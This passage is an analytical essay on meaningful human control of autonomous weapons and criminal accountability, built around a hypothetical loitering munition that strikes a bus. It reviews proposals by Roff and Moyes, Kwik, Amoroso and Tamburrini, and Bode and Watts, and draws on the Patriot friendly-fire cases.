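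The evidence does not establish a customary duty to keep a person in control of each attack. The case for the ICRC's narrower duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects is much stronger, because that duty follows from rules on attacks that most states already accept as custom. Under it, the commander should not have left the weapon circling for an hour over a road that he knew buses might use.

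## Which features human control must have

States that want courts to be able to hold someone responsible for an unlawful strike need more detailed requirements than a duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. They need to specify, for example, whether the operator needs a camera, how many tests are enough and what the weapon should record. Criminal law does not oblige states to keep weapons under control, but it can help them write these requirements because a prosecutor has to prove much the same things in every case.

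### What a prosecutor has to prove

| What the prosecutor must prove | Feature of control that makes this possible | Question in the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the accused knew how likely the weapon was to strike civilians | Predictable behaviour and known error rates | How often does the weapon take a bus for a tank? |
| Intent: he meant to attack the target, knowing what it was | Enough information about the target and its surroundings | What did the commander and the operator know about the vehicles on the road? |
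| Capacity: he could have stopped the attack | Time and technical means to intervene | Could anyone have called off the attack before impact? |
| Duty: stopping it was his job | Named people with authority | Who had to watch for civilian traffic? |
| All of this beyond reasonable doubt | Records that allow investigators to reconstruct the attack | What did the sensors detect, and who saw it? |

These features matter most when nobody planned an unlawful attack and a court has to decide whether someone knowingly took a serious risk or made an honest mistake.

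If nobody has measured the weapon's error rate, the commander can say he didn't know it, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove otherwise. But error rates are hard to establish. Suppose testers show the weapon 300 buses and it mistakes none of them for a tank. A weapon that makes this mistake 1% of the time would still pass the test about 5% of the time, so the result shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 buses without a mistake. They would also have to vary the buses, the roads and the weather. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) repeats a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that seemed very accurate at telling friendly tanks from enemy ones but was really telling overcast skies from sunny ones.

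Information about the surroundings has to be recent as well as accurate. A photograph of an empty road at launch is almost no help in judging what will be on the road fifty minutes later. Suppose a bus uses the road every five minutes, and the weapon mistakes one bus in a hundred for a tank, independently each time. In ten minutes it encounters two buses, and the chance that it attacks at least one is about 2%. In an hour it encounters twelve, and the chance is about 11%.

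An operator is guilty of failing to stop an attack only if he could have stopped it, so designers have to know how long operators take to stop one. They should measure this with tired people who have been watching several weapons for hours, because an engineer who knows that a bus is about to appear will react much faster. Whoever has the duty to stop an attack also needs the authority to do so without asking anyone. The army should name people for the earlier decisions too, such as accepting the test results and approving the use of the weapon over a particular road.

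A weapon that explodes on impact destroys its own memory, so its sensor data survive only if it transmits them before it strikes. An enemy may jam the signal. But the army can always keep the software version, the target profile, the test reports, the orders and a copy of what appeared on the operator's screen. These records would at least show what the commander could have known when he launched the weapon.

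### How other proposals compare

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* lists the three elements that Article 36 proposed in 2013: adequate information, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability. The commander who launched the weapon over the road took a positive action, so whether the commander had meaningful control depended mostly on the other two elements.

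Roff and Moyes (2016) developed these elements in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats. They asked for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. Someone must act while that information is still relevant, timely intervention must be possible, and people must be accountable to a certain standard. They wanted mechanisms for this before, during and after the use of force.

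Their list is close to the one that follows from criminal law, but parts of it serve safety instead. For example, they want a malfunctioning system to degrade gracefully rather than fail catastrophically. They also accept that when a system is very fast, the timely intervention may come from another system or process. An automatic cut-off that recognises buses could save the passengers, but if it fails, a court still has no operator to convict of failing to intervene.

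Roff and Moyes require human control over each attack. A general's approval of a campaign is not enough, because someone at the tactical level must judge the particular attack, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They acknowledge that the law does not settle how far apart in space or time two strikes can be and still belong to one attack, which leaves armies some room to call a long hunt for tanks a single attack.

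Kwik collected statements on human control from 2013 to 2021 and found five common elements, which he arranged in the order a commander meets them. The commander first needs to be aware of the weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact. The commander then chooses whether to use the weapon at all, which armed forces call "weaponeering", and sets limits on its use, which Kwik calls "context control". Awareness and these limits allow the commander to predict what will happen, and these four elements together make the fifth, accountability, possible. Kwik adds that tighter limits, such as a closed road and a short flight, can compensate for a poor understanding of the weapon.

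Kwik connects these steps to criminal law much as the table does. Awareness and prediction supply the mental element, while the choice of weapon and of limits supplies the conduct that caused the violation. The framework removes excuses, but it does not guarantee that anyone is guilty. A careful commander whose weapon hits a bus anyway is probably innocent, so Kwik is too optimistic in writing that accountability "follows naturally" if the commander has done everything properly.

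In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini started from three purposes of human control. First, a person should act as a fail-safe to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians. Second, control should secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. Third, a moral agent, meaning a human being, should make the decisions that affect people's lives, including soldiers' lives. They adapted five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and proposed the two strictest as the default for all weapons.

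| Level | Who does what | When it would be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Always |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for example if people had already chosen the target during planning |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can override it | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems |
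| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | No exception proposed |

States would have to agree on the exceptions. Each would depend on the mission, where the weapon operates and how it works. Level 3 would also be the minimum for weapons that target people in places without civilians, so that someone can check whether an enemy soldier is wounded or surrendering. Learning, swarming and long searches are reasons for the stricter levels because they make a weapon less predictable. The weapon that hit the bus operated at level 5.

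The three purposes partly explain why proposals differ. Naming the people responsible and keeping records mainly serve accountability, although engineers can also use the records to repair the software. Error rates, information and the ability to intervene serve both accountability and the protection of civilians. Reliability protects civilians but can make convictions harder, since the user of a reliable weapon has good reason to trust it. A rule that someone must approve every attack on a real tank mostly serves the moral purpose, because striking a tank is normally lawful and there is no crime to prosecute.

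Someone who cares only about accountability therefore has little reason to accept levels 1 and 2 as the default. An operator at level 3 can have all the knowledge, time and authority that a prosecutor needs to prove, and so can an operator at level 4 if the weapon gives enough warning. Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default depends on their concerns about safety and dignity, and on caution about machines that make errors no person would make.

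*Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (Boutin and Woodcock, 2024) puts more emphasis on the stages before deployment. It proposes "compliance by design", which means addressing legal requirements while engineers are still building the system. The paper's concept of human control also covers software that shapes a decision without firing anything. Compliance by design is sensible for such decision-support systems, where the important choices may include which data to collect and what the screen displays. It does less for criminal responsibility, since people who design software in peacetime are hard to convict of war crimes. It would help a prosecutor mainly through the paperwork, which can show what the designers told the army about the system's weaknesses.

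### Control before use and control during use

An army exercises control before using a weapon through design, testing and limits on targets, area and duration. Control during use means watching the weapon and being able to redirect or stop it. An article in Just Security argues that human control "starts with the code", because unrepresentative training data can make a system systematically misidentify targets and a poor interface can overload its operator. Designing a screen that shows only a red square and the word "tank" also removes much of the operator's control.

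Commanders can do more before launch than choose a road. Kwik mentions commands that forbid a weapon from doing a particular thing, or allow it to fire only after someone has fired at it. Commanders can switch off learning in the field, so that the weapon runs the same software that the testers examined. They can also change the surroundings by closing the road to civilian vehicles, which may prevent more mistakes than a better camera would.

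The live link between operator and weapon is the most disputed element. Kwik found no explicit resistance to the other elements, but some writers consider a link indispensable and others deny that the law requires one. Roff, who thinks that armies control force mainly through processes and rules, belongs with the second group. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she imagines an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, selects a target there and chooses a missile for it. She thinks such an aircraft could be under meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, instead defines control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator, and proposes replacing it with "command".

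In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, explains how control exercised before an autonomous weapon is used could be enough to make commanders responsible for what it does. Devitt borrows the idea of an advance care directive, in which people record what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would likewise sign an "advance control directive" before using the weapon. They would first watch it in simulations, slowed down for systems that act faster than people can think and sped up for systems that spend weeks crossing an ocean. After an incident, lawyers could compare the weapon's behaviour with the directive.

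Such a document would be excellent evidence. If the directive listed confusion between buses and tanks as a known fault, the commander who signed it could hardly deny knowing about it. But the medical comparison is limited, because a patient decides about his own body, whereas the commander decides about passengers who have not consented. A doctor can also notice that the patient's situation differs from the one the directive describes, but nobody is there to notice such a difference when the weapon finds the bus.

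Prior control alone can support criminal responsibility for the decision to launch, as when a commander deliberately sets the weapon to strike buses. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that people can use such systems in a controlled and responsible way if the systems extend their will. But the weapon over the road extended the commander's will to destroy tanks and then destroyed something else. Prior control cannot make him responsible for facts that arose after the launch and he had no reason to expect.

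Prior control is enough when what the commander knows at launch will still be true at impact. Missiles fired at a particular line of tanks meet this condition, even if they divide the tanks among themselves in flight, but a missile that searches along a public road for an hour does not. The Royal Air Force faced a similar problem with its Brimstone missile, which could search an area for vehicles by itself. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force asked for a laser-guided version that let a person choose the target.

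### Four systems

Time is the main constraint on missile defence at close range. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. The Phalanx gun can reportedly track up to six targets at once, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament. Requiring approval for each shot would mainly cause delay. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as an example of a system that can work less well with a person in the loop.

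The important decision comes earlier, when the captain switches the gun to automatic. He can find out whether civilian aircraft are nearby, the gun has a short range, and few other objects approach a ship the way a missile does. Control before use is probably sufficient if he uses automatic mode on the open sea during an attack. But if he leaves the gun on automatic overnight beside a busy airport, a prosecutor can build a case on that decision. The records should therefore show who switched the gun to automatic and what the radar displayed at the time.

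Leaving people out of the decision to attack is much harder to justify for a loitering munition that hunts for targets. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, and the weapon in the bus case had circled for an hour before it attacked. In that time, there are usually thirty seconds to send a picture and wait for approval. Some tanks may escape during the delay, but tanks on a road seldom threaten the operator within seconds, the way a missile threatens a ship. If jamming rules out a link, the commander has to rely on strict limits on area and time. Where buses use the road, he may then have no lawful way to use the weapon.

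A drone swarm can require more decisions than one operator can make in time. If thirty drones each send an operator a target to approve and he needs ten seconds for each, the last approval comes after five minutes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns swarms in crisis management, suggests keeping human control over the mission's purpose, its boundaries and morally significant classifications, while leaving each drone's movements to the machines. If a swarm were searching a road for tanks, an operator would decide whether a vehicle was a tank, and the swarm's software would select which drone attacked it. A person would therefore see the vehicle before any drone could act on a mistake copied from another drone.

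The same paper describes tables of responsibilities that link a swarm's actions to particular engineers, operators and commanders. These would help establish who had which duties, but they would not prove anyone's guilt, since the person listed for "classification" may have received false information. The swarm would also have to store the messages between drones, or investigators could not tell which drone made the original error.

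A decision-support system always has a human approver, but how much control that person has depends heavily on the workload. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can review twelve targets an hour, and a headquarters that wants eighty an hour needs seven approvers. With only two, it must either limit itself to 24 targets an hour or accept that most checks will be inadequate. The officer who decides on the staffing then has more influence on the quality of the decisions than either approver does.

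The person approving an attack also needs to know what the software's recommendation is based on. Amoroso and Tamburrini want commanders and operators to have access to a system's sources of information, in a form they can understand, and an explanation of why it recommends an attack. They conceded in 2019 that such explanations were hard to produce for neural networks. A confidence score is a poor substitute for an explanation. The think tank cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports preliminary evidence that language models make overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations, so a model's stated confidence of 95% may not match any error rate that testers have measured.

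*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats the capacity to decide as shared by people and AI and impossible to understand by studying either alone. This may describe a targeting office well, but a court still has to assess one person's state of mind. The records should therefore show what source material the approver had, whether he opened it, and how many other targets were waiting.

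### Supervision at machine speed

Critics object that a person who supervises a fast machine controls it in name only. The best evidence comes from air defence, where armed forces have used automatic systems for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four systems involved in mistakenly shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They also think that governments came to regard a reduced human role as normal through years of such practice, while diplomats in Geneva were still debating what control should mean.

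Hawley (2017) reached a similar view in *Patriot Wars*. He was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few chances to influence its decisions. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit by mistake, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds.

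After two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, a general asked how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley answered that people are very bad at this and that training solves only part of the problem. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that the official requirement of "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

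This is a convincing case against treating a supervisor as proof of control, but not against the features themselves. Bode and Watts want operators to understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it fails, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions and abort the use of force. Any good checklist for the bus case would include much the same conditions. Where operators cannot meet them, the army should treat the weapon as unsupervised and rely on control before use. If that is not enough for a particular place, it should not use the weapon there.

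Bode and Watts go further and want international law to make their conditions hard limits in specific targeting decisions. They consider control during use decisive and give less weight to earlier stages. This seems right for the loitering munition and the decision-support system. But if a gun has ten seconds to save a ship, applying their approach strictly would probably prohibit automatic mode even on an empty sea, where the crew would lose protection and civilians would gain little. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that military systems may also operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Lack of communications is a reason to restrict where an army sends such a weapon, and so is speed, unless the incoming threat makes that speed necessary.

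### Operators who take the blame

The other objection is that human control gives armies somebody to blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest to a system, usually the operator, takes the blame for failures the wider system caused. The damage to the operator's reputation protects the organisation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

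Something similar happened in the second Patriot incident. The first had destroyed a British Tornado, and commanders had responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile on the radar. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the launchers to "ready" because he wanted to be prepared. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

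An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the army had trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army had staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and cut their training, although Hawley had warned about the army's use of automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the investigating team later told Hawley that he had predicted everything that went wrong in that paper.

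*Machine Failing* (2024) finds the same pattern across four cases, including the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings. It concludes that the users made mistakes, but that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors set them up to fail. If so, a duty of control that falls only on operators would put most of the legal risk on the people with the least influence.

*Humanity in war* proposes that criminal courts require effective control as a condition of guilt, in addition to causation and intent. An operator who presses the button under extreme pressure may meet those two tests although he had little real choice, and he knows that he will have to justify himself if he overrules a machine that turns out to have been right. At the ICC the new condition would seldom change the result, because an operator who believed what the screen showed would already lack the knowledge required for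 guilt. It would matter more in a court where recklessness is enough for guilt, since an operator might have sensed a risk but had only four seconds to think about it.

Even a good rule for criminal trials would not have helped the tactical director, who faced a reprimand, not prosecution. Armies can discipline people without proving intent, and newspapers can blame them on even less evidence. The better protection is to divide responsibility according to who makes each decision. Someone should sign for the error rate, someone for the design of the screen, and someone for the number of targets each operator has to handle. No one should have a duty to stop attacks unless tests have shown that people in that position can do it.

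Records that cover only the operator's console can make it harder to assign responsibility correctly. Suppose a log shows that an operator looked at a bus for three seconds without pressing the button to stop the weapon. That log is powerful evidence, and investigators will find it first. They also need the test report showing that operators took four and a half seconds to stop the weapon, and the name of the official who read that report and still approved the console.
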